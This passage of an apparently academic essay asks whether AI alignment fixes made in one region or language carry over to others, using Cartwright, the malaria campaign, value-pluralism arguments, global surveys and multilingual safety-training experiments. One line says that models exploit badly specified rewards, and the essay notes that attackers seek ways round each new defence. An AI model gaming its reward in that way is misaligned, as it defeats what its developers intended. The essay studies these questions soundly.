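Khosrowi suggests asking people in the new setting. Villagers can often say what they would do with a net, and local experts can often foresee how a custom will interfere with a plan. This is a good argument for African expertise in alignment work, and it doesn't depend on any claim about universal mechanisms.

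Unlike the bed-net planner, alignment researchers can run a corrected model on requests from another region before anyone there uses it, at little cost and without endangering anybody. They can therefore escape the circle fairly easily when they study the model's own behaviour, at least where somebody has collected realistic requests, but escaping it is much harder when they study what people do with the answers.

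### The conditions a cause needs

*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) begins with a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell quickly, and World Bank evaluators attributed between half and three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. A project in Bangladesh copied the model. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the areas the project covered as in those it did not, although mothers in the project knew more about caring for children.

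The project had gone wrong in two ways. Families often gave the child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which then went to somebody else. The project had also taught people who did not control the food, because in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping and in many homes the mother-in-law runs the women's side of the household.

Cartwright thinks that Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh probably share the causal principle that children eat better when the person who controls their food knows what is good for them, puts them first and has extra food to give. Mothers fitted that description in Tamil Nadu but often did not in Bangladesh. The more abstract a principle is, the more widely it holds, but the harder it is to know what it requires in a given place. "Models exploit badly specified rewards" is an abstract principle that probably holds everywhere, but a developer can't learn from it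 which rewards are badly specified for users in Kigali.

A cause also needs what Cartwright calls support factors to have any effect. Many countries wanted to copy Mexico's scheme of paying mothers who took their children for check-ups, but some lacked the clinics. In alignment, training on human feedback needs raters who can recognise a bad answer. A developer who uses doctors who read English to remove overconfident medical advice in English would need doctors who read Igala to do the same in Igala.

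Abstract principles can also make evidence from one setting useful in a very different one. Cartwright's example is gravity. Galileo could measure its strength by rolling balls down a slope, and a century later Euler could use the same constant to calculate the path of a cannonball. This worked because physicists had good reason to think the constant was the same in both cases, which the rolling balls alone could not have shown. The shared-failure claim likewise requires good reason to think that each repair will work elsewhere, and a repair's success where it was first tried is not enough.

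### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the mistake of reusing a technical solution in a social setting it wasn't designed for the "portability trap". Programmers learn early to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this, because predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an applicant will be a bad employee all look like the same mathematical task. Selbst and colleagues argue that a system properly designed to be fair in one setting will not be portable. Even two court districts may have such different concerns that a tool does not transfer well between them. Ireri and colleagues draw on this idea in their argument about evaluations.

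They also object to the kind of theory Ben-David and colleagues developed, because it treats a change of setting as only a change in inputs and correct answers. A court also includes judges, who may follow a computer's advice, ignore it or follow it selectively, so a guarantee about the advice does not extend to who goes to jail.

Formally, λ can account for all this. If a wrong dose is harmless in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription but deadly in a clinic without one, the correct decision about the same request differs between the two, and that difference counts towards λ. But λ then cannot be estimated from the requests alone, because someone would also have to study the clinic.

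The objection is strong for failures of fairness, which is a property of institutions, and for advice whose effect depends on who checks it. It is much weaker for instructions for making a nerve agent, which a model should refuse to give in any district.

### The malaria campaign

The history of malaria eradication, which Ireri and colleagues use as an example, is more complicated than their short account. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955. Ireri and colleagues say the programme ended in 1966, but *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) follows it to 1969, when the Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate the disease in the near future and should aim to control it.

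The main method was to spray the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that kills mosquitoes resting there and needs renewing only once or twice a year. Early trials had gone very well. According to Nájera and colleagues, the planners assumed they knew all they needed to without further research, and they tried to prevent any local changes to the central plan. They abandoned older measures such as draining marshes. International money went only to countries that adopted both the goal and the method, and the organisers preferred newly trained staff to experienced malaria specialists because the specialists might want to adapt the plan.

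According to *The Global Health System*, the programme had considerable success in 25 countries, but these were mostly islands or relatively rich countries, plus a few poor ones with good health services and seasonal malaria. Elsewhere the uniform plan ran into trouble. In southern Mexico the mosquitoes avoided the insecticide. Sri Lanka, once a model for training specialists, had an epidemic in 1968 and 1969 after its monitoring system failed to respond to four years of worsening figures. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* says the campaign was oversimplified and standardised because of its urgency, and that countries without well-developed public health services could not maintain their gains.

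It is only partly accurate to say that the remedy failed in tropical Africa, because the programme left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. *A sticky situation* attributes the programme's limited activity there to worries about operational and technical difficulties. Delegates had objected in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, and by 1969, according to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, the programme had recognised that eliminating it there was impossible with the tools of the time. Money was also a problem, because the United States, which had provided more than 85 per cent of the campaign's special fund, stopped contributing in 1963. So Africa is not a clean test of a uniform remedy. Mexico and Sri Lanka are better evidence, because the programme was really at work there.

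Still, the malaria case seriously weakens the claim about misalignment. Scientists had understood how mosquitoes transmit malaria since the end of the nineteenth century, but this knowledge, though valid everywhere, did not give them a remedy that worked everywhere. The claim about misalignment also relies on a shared cause having a shared remedy, and Ireri and colleagues give no further reason why this should hold for misalignment when it did not for malaria.

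African alignment research differs from the malaria programme in two ways that should help its results transfer. The malaria programme took a method that had worked in easier places and planned to extend it to the hardest, whereas African alignment research would often start with the harder case, which is the favourable direction in the language example above. Spraying also required trained teams and supplies at every house, while a company can correct a model once and send the new version to all its users. Repairs to problems inside a shared model should therefore transfer much better than DDT spraying did. They may not last, though, because people who attack AI models look for ways round each new defence, much as mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT by 1951.

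The campaign against smallpox shows that a shared hazard can have a worldwide solution. Its planners had studied the failure of the malaria programme. Nájera and colleagues report that the smallpox planners set out principles and example methods instead of issuing directives as the malaria planners had, fitted each national programme into the country's own health system and social setting, and kept research going throughout. Smallpox and malaria are very different diseases, so these methods can't fully explain why the smallpox campaign succeeded.

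People may also want opposite things from a model, as with the contested 10 per cent of requests. The malaria and smallpox campaigns did not face this difficulty, because hardly anyone wants either disease and a remedy that worked would have been welcome anywhere. If a company settles a contested request the way people in Lagos prefer and sends the update to everybody, users in Manila get the same answer, whether or not they agree with it.

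## Whether people in different regions want the same thing from AI

Whether a model is aligned depends on what somebody wants from it, so the shared-failure claim requires people in different regions to want the same thing, as well as failures to have common causes. Where people in two regions want opposite answers to the same request, λ, the loss from that disagreement, is above zero, and work in one region alone cannot remove it. Philosophers have asked whether people with different moral beliefs could still accept one set of principles for AI, and researchers have asked people around the world what they want from it.

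### Each society's own principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, sets aside the search for a true moral theory to program into machines. Gabriel points out that even someone who found that theory could not convince everyone through evidence and reasoning alone, because reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it.

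A machine cannot work out how it ought to act by studying what people do, since whole populations can be mistaken. Gabriel refers here to the Moral Machine experiment, published by Awad and colleagues in 2018, which asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The choice most people in a country made is not necessarily the one a car ought to act on.

One option is to align each AI system with the principles of justice that its society endorses. People would then live with AI under rules they already accept. Critics of American parole software reason this way when they judge it by the standards of fairness in American criminal justice. If this option were enough, work on values would be separable by region, and Kenyan work on what a model should do would serve only Kenyans.

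Gabriel gives three reasons for looking beyond local principles to global ones. Some local principles are harmful. A practice can be oppressive even if it is popular, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people in it. Some limits may therefore have to hold even where a majority rejects them.

Local principles may also be incompatible. The psychologist Joshua Greene describes a "tragedy of common sense morality", in which decent groups come into conflict because each sincerely acts on its own idea of what is right. Suppose two countries share a river and let AI agents negotiate over its water. One country believes the water belongs to whoever used it first, and the other believes it should go to whoever needs it most. Each agent is aligned with its own society, but the two agents can't agree.

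Finally, advanced AI may not divide by territory. Governments have tried to control the internet within their borders, but its common design and protocols still shape how it works everywhere, and the same may be true of AI.

These are good reasons for wanting a common target, but they do not show that one exists. The worry about harmful practices assumes disagreement, since nobody needs to override a majority that already accepts the limit. The prediction about territory is also open to doubt, because developers can make a model answer differently in different countries by telling it where each request comes from.

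### An overlapping consensus

To find principles with wider support, Gabriel turns to the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies could live under the same political principles. Rawls's answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles on a particular subject for their own reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. One person supports them because human life is sacred, another because the state owes them to its citizens under a kind of contract, and a third because human rights have a good record of protecting people's welfare. All three can agree that AI must not help anyone torture prisoners, even if they disagree about God or the state.

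Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) develop this proposal in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. They note that the committee that drafted the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights included members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as the Western powers. Support for human rights also appears in African, Islamic and Confucian traditions.

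Moral universalists hold that some principles apply to everybody, whatever their culture accepts, while relativists hold that right and wrong depend on a culture's own standards. For a relativist, what one society condemns as a human rights violation may be proper in another, and Western countries should not press their ideas on other countries.

Prabhakaran and colleagues reply with what the political scientist Jack Donnelly calls "relative universality". On this view, human rights are a minimal response to the dangers that modern institutions pose to human dignity. For instance, a country with police and prisons needs some protection against arbitrary arrest, whatever its traditions. They concede that Western governments have sometimes used human rights for their own ends, but point out that anti-colonial movements, indigenous peoples and protesters in the Arab Spring have claimed the same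 rights.

This is a convincing answer to the charge that human rights are merely Western. The shared-failure claim, though, depends on people accepting the same target, not on universalism being true. People could accept the same target even if relativism were correct, and they might not accept it even if some principles were binding on everyone.

It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour such a consensus could settle. Gabriel observes that rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give limited guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Prabhakaran and colleagues call respect for human rights necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. The right to life gives a developer a clear reason to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. The right to free expression is a reason to let the model write a rude poem about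 the head of state, but people who accept that right may still disagree about whether it should.

Gabriel discusses a review of 84 codes of AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but disagreed substantially about what these words mean, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing the codes, so even the agreement on words was mostly among richer countries. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature.

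Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, has published an essay calling for an overlapping consensus drawn largely from the global South and Europe. According to the essay, the European Union's AI rules are themselves an unwelcome imposition on Africa, because they rest on individual privacy and autonomy and may not suit societies that value community more. It recommends ubuntu, an African ethic of harmony and the common good, as a source of standards for the rest of the world too. Like Ireri and colleagues, the essay presents African work as a benefit to everyone. But users in London can receive a correction to a shared model without noticing it, whereas they would have to be persuaded to accept an ethic such as ubuntu.

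Gabriel also considers what people would choose if they did not know who they were, a thought experiment Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Somebody who might turn out to be a Rwandan farmer or a Californian engineer would probably want AI to be safe. They might also insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. On a strong version of this principle, an AI system would not count as aligned until it benefited the world's poorest people. Adapting models to poor countries would then be part of alignment by definition, which is a better reason for African research than shared mechanisms can provide. But this agreement is hypothetical, and a company in San Francisco already knows its own position, so it may not accept the principle.

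### Living together without agreement

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that AI needs a moral consensus. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, an assumption they find behind much alignment research. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They point out that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They suggest treating the axiom as optional, as geometers treat Euclid's rule about parallel lines. Without it, they would ask, "How can we live together?"

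Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality, which consists of bare ideas such as fairness, and thick morality, the detailed customs that give those ideas content in a particular community. Almost everyone may favour fairness, but in different places it can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards in proportion to effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. Leibo and colleagues add that people cannot reliably tell by introspection which of their own rules other cultures share. A developer in California who writes down supposedly neutral principles will therefore include some Californian ones without noticing.

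In their view, an AI system that seems misaligned has usually behaved inappropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians but unacceptable from one that answers questions about broken printers. People can see whether they are in a library or a casino, but a model often receives only the text of a request, so its developer makes it bland enough for the strictest setting. They propose giving models more information about their surroundings, letting communities shape the rules, updating those rules continually, and dividing authority among users, companies and regulators.

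This is a serious challenge to the idea that one correction can work for everyone. Still, the cause the group gives for blandness is a shared one, because models everywhere lack information about who is asking and why. A general method for supplying that information could help in both Lagos and London, although each place would have to contribute its own norms.

Leibo and colleagues also accept some common limits. They would let communities customise AI only within "broader societal constraints", and they concede that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held procedural norms and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these norms as products of history, not timeless truths. This makes little difference to the shared-failure claim, because a limit can guide developers for as long as people share it, even if it is not timeless.

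Some argue that even an aim as widely shared as preventing human extinction becomes contested once people make it concrete, because they must then decide what sacrifices are acceptable now and who should make them. Some cultures also place sacred values above survival.

### Majorities and aspirations

Respecting local values becomes uncomfortable when most people in a place hold values that developers publicly reject. Kazeev and Phan (2026) collect examples in *Position*. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that a majority rejects homosexuality. A model would have to either accommodate these views or overrule local opinion.

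Kazeev and Phan want developers to hold every model to a minimum standard, whatever its users prefer. The model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Beyond that standard, it should adapt to the user's circumstances. For example, it should work out which country's law applies to a contract, and it should not give career advice that assumes everyone puts themselves before their family.

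They argue that the floor matches what people want on reflection. People say they want accurate AI, but they tend to reward answers that agree with them. They want honest institutions, but many live with dishonest ones. Roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through personal connections, and 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

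Accuracy and competence make a good common target. A nurse in Kigali and a nurse in Oslo both want the right dose. But this standard is too low to exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. They report that 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex relations. A state could apply such a law openly and predictably, and a model could help it do so competently, accurately and honestly. Ruling that out takes a moral principle, such as a human right to privacy, and people disagree about such principles.

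They answer the charge that their floor is a product of Western culture by saying that each part of it has a standard outside popular opinion. Accuracy depends on the facts, for example, and competence on results. They admit that the choice to rely on such standards comes from a particular tradition. Their answer works well for accuracy but is weaker for the rule of law, because a predictable legal system can still be unjust.

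### A target that moves

Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) that human values do not supply a single, fixed target. Somebody must decide what the target should be, although people's values conflict, and then find out what people want, although behaviour is only partial evidence of it. The target also changes with time, as views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have over recent decades.

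AI may even cause some of the change, an effect Großmann calls "performative target shift". For instance, people who talk to AI agents every day may gradually accept that these agents act on their own initiative, and then approve of behaviour they would once have called misaligned. If so, a developer who later surveys its users about whether the model suits them is partly measuring the model's influence on them.

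Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have since proposed aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, which would not require people to agree on values. Großmann considers this more plausible than a single correct set of values but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

If the target of alignment changes, every fix may need revising, and no region's work can be complete. This counts against the completeness reading of the shared-failure claim. It counts equally against separability, because no region has a fixed and unanimous set of values. Großmann also accepts that developers can sometimes specify a narrow target, such as restricting an AI agent to approved actions. People in different regions may therefore share many particular targets without sharing a complete system of values.

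### Hopes, fears and rules

Surveys can partly show how much people's wishes for AI differ, but many measure hopes and fears instead. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, though people in Western countries were much more worried than others. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that more than 90 per cent of those polled in China and Vietnam believed AI would mostly make daily life better, while 36 per cent of Americans saw it as mostly helpful.

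Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) found that 55 per cent of adults in the median high-income country expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36 per cent in the median middle-income country.

These figures do not show that Americans and Vietnamese people want different things. Cave quotes the Vietnam director of a start-up network, who thinks people there are mostly excited because Vietnamese workers are still cheap enough to compete with AI agents. An American and a Vietnamese worker may both want to keep a good job and differ only in whether they think AI threatens it. Opinions may also change quickly in places where the subject is new. In the median middle-income country, 28 per cent had heard nothing about AI, compared with 9 per cent in the median high-income country.

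Complaints can also look more regional than they are. The charity Restless Development and two universities surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35, mostly in Africa and South Asia, and some described AI tools as "Americanised". allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* quotes a Ugandan woman who finds that AI barely knows the spelling and grammar of Luganda, her native language. She wants AI to work well in her language, as it already does for English speakers.

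Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to measuring what people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, showing them pairs of imaginary regulations and asking which they preferred. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave control to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Varying these features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

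People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two questions, and it was much the same for AI in workplaces, policing and war. The results by country were less uniform:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
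| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference, leaning to safety | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

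Lundgren and Tallberg stress the similarity, and they are mostly right about the general principle of safety. But a person who chose "safety" might have been thinking of surveillance, lost jobs or autonomous weapons, and the survey could not show whether people would agree about a particular case. Opinion also differed within countries. People who thought AI risky preferred safety more strongly than those who did not, and respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs preferred it less strongly than everyone else.

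People agree even less about who should set the rules. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 12 countries, most of them middle-income. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35 per cent trusted the United States and 34 per cent the European Union. In half of the countries, people trusted their own government more than any of the three. People everywhere may want safe AI and still object to someone else's definition of safety.

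### Agreement on accuracy, disagreement on answers

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compared what people said they wanted from AI in general with the answers they liked. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants typed a question, often about something controversial, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

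Before the conversations, participants also rated how much various qualities mattered in a model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little variation. Participants disagreed more about how much it mattered that a model was aligned with people's values. Those ratings averaged 54 and were spread widely across the scale.

Even people who agree that AI should be truthful can mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied the instructions that the same 1,500 people wrote for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. But some people wanted claims backed by reliable sources or experts, some wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views they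 thought others were suppressing. On a disputed subject such as vaccines, an answer that gave only the expert consensus would please the first group and annoy the last.

People openly disagreed on other points. Among those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Among those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected, often on grounds of censorship. These percentages are approximate because two people who sorted the same sample of answers into categories agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Participants wrote only a few sentences each, so they may have left out wishes they took for granted.

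People in different regions can also use the same word to mean different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a study in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians meant that the AI should produce good output, while the Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to the individual. A company that improved accessibility in the Nigerian sense would follow the shared principle without giving the Germans and Japanese what they wanted.

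### Differences between countries and within them

Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences among models differed somewhat by region. One small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. But rankings based on samples of 100 people varied considerably by chance and also changed with the topic of conversation, so place of birth was only one of several influences.

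The written instructions allow a more direct comparison. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and people with postgraduate degrees were 11 points more likely. Men were 12.5 points less likely to ask for a friendly, caring AI. A division between Africa and the West describes these results poorly, because some of the largest regional differences were within Europe. Participants from Germanic countries were 21 points more likely to ask for caution, and those from Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for a model that adapted to the user or the occasion. Sub-Saharan Africans were 8 points less likely to ask for a range of viewpoints.

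The study's findings are weak evidence about Africa, however. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the African participants came from a single country. Everyone in the study was an English-speaking online worker, and such workers from different countries probably resemble each other more than their compatriots do. The researchers also used the same data to choose which characteristics to compare and to make the comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

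The evidence of disagreement within a single country is stronger, because Kirk and colleagues recruited a representative sample of Americans. They calculated how often a person would rate a given model highest when comparing it with three others chosen at random. Even the most popular model won only 45 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25 per cent. People who asked nearly the same question also rated the answers differently. One group of such questions, on whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

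Regional alignment work is separable only if people within a region agree with each other much more than with outsiders. PRISM provides little evidence of that, which weakens the case for treating a region as the natural unit of alignment. A model built for the United States would disappoint many Americans, and one built for Nigeria would presumably disappoint many Nigerians.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average satisfaction of the whole population was higher than when a representative 100 did, but non-white Americans were worse off. A correction that one region makes for the whole world could likewise raise average satisfaction while making AI worse for some people, and a developer who looked only at the average would not notice.

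All of these comparisons may understate how much people disagree, because participants could choose only among the answers that models gave them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares people's preferences in five countries and five languages with the default answers of a range of models, and finds that the preferences vary far more than the answers. Suppose someone asks whether a grown son should obey his father, and every model gives the same balanced answer about independence and respect. A person who thinks the answer is simply yes cannot express that preference. The usual methods of collecting preferences therefore miss even well-known differences in values around the world, so the researchers collected their own preference data with a new way of sampling answers. If an ordinary comparison in Lagos and Manila produced the same winner in both cities, that might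 only show that the models had offered people in both places similar answers.

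## Training experiments that test whether safety carries over

Researchers can use experiments to partly determine whether a correction made for one group of users also works for another. They train a model to handle one set of harmful requests, then count its harmful answers to a different set.

### The Aya experiment

The experiment closest to the shared-failure claim is reported in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (June 2024). Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino to write requests that might draw a harmful answer from a model. The writers marked each of the 7,419 requests as a global or a local harm. A question about a method of suicide counted as global. A Filipino request asking why the Badjao shouldn't go to school counted as local, because a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous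 people whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the requests were local, ranging from 19 per cent in Arabic to 49 per cent in Filipino.

This was too little material to train on, so the group took 100 requests per language, half global and half local, and had a model write variations on them. Two models answered each variation, and OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the better answer. The group then fine-tuned Aya 23, a model with eight billion weights, on these pairs of answers mixed with a larger number of ordinary tasks. The training covered the six languages that Aya 23 supported, which left out Serbian and Filipino.

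Fine-tuning had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses the rejected ones. For a request x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for language or culture, so how far the change spreads beyond the training requests depends on how the model generalises.

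To find out, the group trained one version of the model only on global harms, one only on local harms and one on both. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after both stages of fine-tuning, as judged by GPT-4. The figures for the original model are calculated from the reductions the group reports.

| Test requests | Original model | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
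|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global harms | about 36 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |
| Local harms | about 26 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

Training on local harms alone cut harmful answers to global requests by 77.8 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent for training on global harms. This is good evidence for the repair reading of the shared-failure claim, because local harms are the ones most likely to need a separate solution in each place. If the model had only memorised which insults offend which people, it would not have become better at handling a question about suicide.

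Transfer also ran the other way, since training on global harms cut local harm by 59.3 per cent. This supports repair too, but it makes regional work look less necessary, because a laboratory that knew nothing about the Badjao would still have got most of the benefit. Training on local examples cut local harm by more, 71.1 per cent, so those examples were not redundant. The model still gave harmful answers to 7.6 per cent of the local requests after that training.

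Two other results are reasons for caution about the 77.8 per cent figure. The advantage of local examples was much smaller when the group stopped after the imitation stage (69.5 per cent against 64.8). The version trained on both kinds of harm also did worse than the version trained on local harms alone, and the group could not fully explain why.

Using GPT-4 as the judge is another weakness. Native speakers who rated a sample of answers found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did: 56.7 per cent against 30.8 for the original model, and 30.5 against 14.4 after both stages. By their count, training still removed nearly half of the harm. But they rated only the main models, so the comparison between local and global training relies only on GPT-4's ratings. The group suspects that such judges are poorly calibrated for local harm.

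The design also limits what the experiment can show about regions. The "local" training set pooled the local harms of all six languages, and the group tested the model in those same six. The experiment therefore measured transfer between kinds of harm. To test the shared-failure claim, the group would have needed to train a model on the local harms of, for example, Hindi speakers and test it on those of Russian speakers. The gains also varied by language. Harmful answers fell by 79.0 per cent in Arabic and 72.4 per cent in Hindi but by only 32.1 per cent in French, where local harm rose.

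### Training in one language and testing in the others

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, came closer to testing transfer between places. They started from versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had lost the tendency to refuse, so any refusals would have to come from the new training. They trained the smaller model, which has eight billion weights, on 2,889 examples in one European language, then sent it 1,400 harmful requests in each of twelve languages. They repeated this for every language. For four of the training languages, the table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer.

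| Training language | Tested in the same language | Tested in English | Tested in Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 35.0 | 8.1 |

Training in any of the twelve languages reduced harmful answers in all the others, which is encouraging for the repair reading. But the benefits of training in English and French spread furthest, and those of training in Latvian and Lithuanian spread least. Training also carried over between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

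This is evidence against the idea that a safeguard built in the harder setting will also hold in the easier one. The model trained in Slovenian was almost as safe in Slovenian as the English-trained model was in English, yet it gave harmful answers to 18.2 per cent of English requests. If Hausa behaves like Slovenian, a repair made only in Hausa would leave much of the problem unfixed in London. In practice, the developer would probably add Hausa examples to a model that already refuses well in English, so the loss of safety in English would be smaller than in this experiment.

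Training in English alone was not enough either. The larger model, with 70 billion weights, still gave harmful answers to 19.8 per cent of Slovenian requests and 13.5 per cent of Slovak ones. Its harmful answers averaged 9.1 per cent across the six languages with fewer resources, compared with 0.8 per cent after training in all twelve languages. The twelve-language set also had twelve times as many examples, which may explain some of the difference.

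On the smaller model, English-only training produced fewer harmful answers in those six languages than balanced training did, but the model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40 per cent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak user might get a safe answer she can't read, which would still count as a success if only harmful answers were measured.

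### From a few languages to many

Writing good answers in dozens of languages is expensive, so Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used a model's behaviour in English to train the same model in other languages. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a harmful request in both English and another language, such as Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The other copy, the student, receives only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's choice of each word closer to the teacher's. The method needs good translations of the requests, but nobody has to write answers in Bengali.

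The group trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested on those four plus Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method cut the average failure rate from 21.2 to 2.0 per cent. The improvement carried over to Swahili, which was not a training language. Its failure rate fell from 69.5 to 4.1 per cent, whereas ordinary DPO left it at 53.3 per cent.

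Swahili gained far less on Qwen-3-8B, a Chinese model, where its failure rate fell from 94.9 to 63.8 per cent. The group counted unusable replies as failures, and these made up 57.1 of the 63.8 points, so only 6.7 per cent of the replies were unsafe. The model reasoned in English that it should refuse but could not write a proper refusal in Swahili. Javanese barely improved on this model, from 19.7 to about 17 per cent.

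A safeguard can't be much better than the model's command of the language, and improving a model's Swahili takes more Swahili text, which safety training does not supply. *LSR* cites earlier work with a similar pattern, in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in high-resource languages but only about 20 per cent in low-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, likewise traces most failures of transfer to thin coverage of the language in pre-training. The large gains for Hindi and Arabic in the Aya experiment are consistent with this, since both languages have far more digital text than Swahili or Hausa.

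The method of Qin and colleagues transfers safety from a language in which the model is already strong to other languages. The teaching language need not be English, since Chinese worked nearly as well for the Qwen model, but a language in which the model has weak safeguards would not work. The result shows that a laboratory in San Francisco or Shanghai can do a good deal for Swahili speakers, but not that work in Swahili helps anyone else.

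The widest test so far covers 60 languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a model translate harmful English requests, and they produced harmless counterparts so that training would also teach models when not to refuse. They trained models on 44 languages and tested them on those and 16 more. Before training, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 16.0 per cent of the translated requests in both the training languages and the held-out ones. After training, it did so for 2.0 per cent in the training languages and 2.1 per cent in the held-out ones. For Apertus, a Swiss model, harmful answers fell from 10.2 to 1.1 per cent in the training languages and from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent in the others.

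Here too, the averages hide weak results in some languages. Hausa, a held-out language, improved only from 11.1 to 6.9 per cent on Apertus. On Olmo, an American open model, Nepali ended at 7.5 per cent. Amharic got much worse on Olmo, rising from 5.8 to 23.1 per cent, although it was a training language. Olmo may have written too little usable Amharic before the training to do much harm, but that is a guess. On Apertus, Amharic fell from 31.8 to 1.3 per cent, so the problem lies in the combination of model and language. A developer who had made one model safer in Amharic could not assume that the same data would work for another.

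### Cultural knowledge and the cost of repair

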